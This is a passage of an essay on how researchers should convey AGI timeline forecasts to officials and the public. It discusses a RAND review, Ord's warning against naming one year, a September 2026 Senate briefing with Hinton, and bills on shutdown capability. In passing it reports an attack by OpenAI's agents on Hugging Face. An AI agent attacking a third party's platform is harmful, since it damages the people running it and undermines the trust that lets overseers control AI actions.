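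They also claim that people who expect AGI to transform society face a "high argumentative burden" and must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. This burden is heavy for anyone who says the transformation is inevitable, but much lighter for someone who gives it a 25% chance. If the three claims were independent and together sufficient, a probability of 63% for each would give 25%. A forecast for the next five years also doesn't need exponential progress to continue after that.

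Fisher and Severini worry that believing AGI is inevitable will push governments and companies into a race to build it. That is a good reason to avoid the word "inevitable", though it doesn't make AGI less likely. Historians could help officials judge whether earlier technologies are a useful guide, but people who test the latest systems are better placed to judge whether those systems are still improving.

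#### Acting without a consensus

Sarma and colleagues conclude that "Waiting for consensus is not a strategy", because experts will probably keep disagreeing until AGI either arrives or clearly fails to. They advise governments to prepare for serious AGI scenarios without first agreeing on their probability, much as military planners do for a possible war over Taiwan. Different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do, support for research should continue whatever the forecast, and help for displaced workers can respond to changes in the labor market, as long as the government has set up the programs in advance.

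This is good advice for preparations that would help on any timeline, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. The probability still matters for burdensome measures. The review itself warns that talk of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution and that bad rules could favor large companies over small ones.

The review also illustrates how hard it is to find advice that is independent of the AI companies. Language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft. The human researchers disclose this, checked every citation, and noticed no systematic bias in the models' errors, though they acknowledge that different models may share the same blind spots. They also thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for comments, along with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to spread slowly.

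#### Naming a single year

In his Forethought essay, Ord warns against giving policymakers a single date. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, but his 80% range extended past 2050. Ord thinks if Kokotajlo had just said "4 years", almost everyone would have heard something like "between 3 and 5 years". Ord says most people treat a named year as the moment they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

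Ord suggests that a smart policymaker who understood the whole distribution would reply that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen. Ord calls this a pretty good summary, though it leaves out some information. Kokotajlo's forecast gave 28% to the current presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later ones. An official who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

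However, a very broad range is hard to prove wrong, which makes it less useful than specific dates for judging a forecaster later. The researcher can avoid this problem by giving probabilities for several dates. She might tell a senator that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by October 2027, 25% by 2031 and 50% by 2040. She should add that, by her own figures, AGI probably won't arrive by 2031.

#### The September 2026 briefing

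On September 16, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing on AI for members of Congress. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. Sanders invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). The only Republican was Senator John Kennedy.

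NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that Hinton, when asked how long lawmakers had to act, said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He added that predictions for the arrival of superintelligence had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now said only a few.

Hinton was giving Congress a deadline, not predicting that superintelligence will arrive within a year. If a law takes two years to pass and take effect, and dangerous systems might arrive in three, Congress has one year to start. But Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reported that humans had about a year "to control AI", and the SBS headline said that without safeguards, people would probably lose control within a year. If nothing dramatic happens by September 2027, many readers will think Hinton was wrong.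 Ord warned about this risk, and Hinton could have reduced it by explaining how he arrived at the one-year deadline.

The briefing is a less clear test of the RAND review's advice, because disagreement among experts wasn't the main obstacle. According to SBS, Kennedy said even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity as a superior, independent species would be enough to take it seriously, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution. He had asked the Senate to fast-track his own bill to keep AI agents under human control, but Senator Rand Paul refused the unanimous consent it needed. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said progress required the parties to agree and it was still unclear whether they could. More evidence for short timelines might not have helped, since Kennedy already accepted a much lower probability than the researcher's 25% as a reason to act.

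The bills also needed different amounts of evidence to justify them. Mint describes one by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would require developers to keep the ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. The Hugging Face attack was already a reason to want this, whatever one thinks about AGI. Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and temporarily stopping advanced AI development, which would mean giving up far more if the danger turned out to be distant. Supporters of his plan therefore have more to prove, and their case depends more on the researcher's forecast.

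A senator who couldn't assess the arguments had some reason to trust Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. But the announced speakers didn't include a prominent skeptic of short timelines. Cotra had written one of the reports that Karnofsky relied on and had commented on the RAND review, so a senator who read both and attended the briefing would not have had three fully independent sources. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reported that the meeting was closed, so outsiders have to rely on what participants said about it. Publishing a written forecast from each speaker afterward would have let everyone compare the forecasts and check them later.

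### The general public

Most people have no decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, and little means of checking a forecast. Anyone who wants their attention or their vote should make the case first. People who aren't convinced can carry on as before without having to refute anything. Toner told Congress in 2024 that public and policy discussions often treated AGI as science fiction or marketing, while engineers at large technology companies were seriously trying to build it. Some of the public's disbelief may therefore be distrust of the companies, and more predictions from their executives won't remove it.

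A student starting a four-year degree in the autumn of 2026 might wonder whether there is any point. If the researcher's 25% is spread evenly over the five years, there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive before the student graduates. This might be a reason to choose a flexible subject. Someone who tells the student to skip college because AGI is coming needs a much stronger case, including an argument that the degree would be worthless after AGI arrives.

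The public can also mistake a difference in emphasis for a disagreement. In the Forethought essay, Ord observes that people who are excited or worried about AI tend to say it could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter so much. More conservative people tend to say it will probably take 10 or 20 years. He believes both. The researcher could also truthfully say that AGI might arrive by 2031 or that it probably won't. People who heard only the first statement might expect AGI by then, while those who heard only the second might dismiss the possibility, so she should say both and give the 25% probability.
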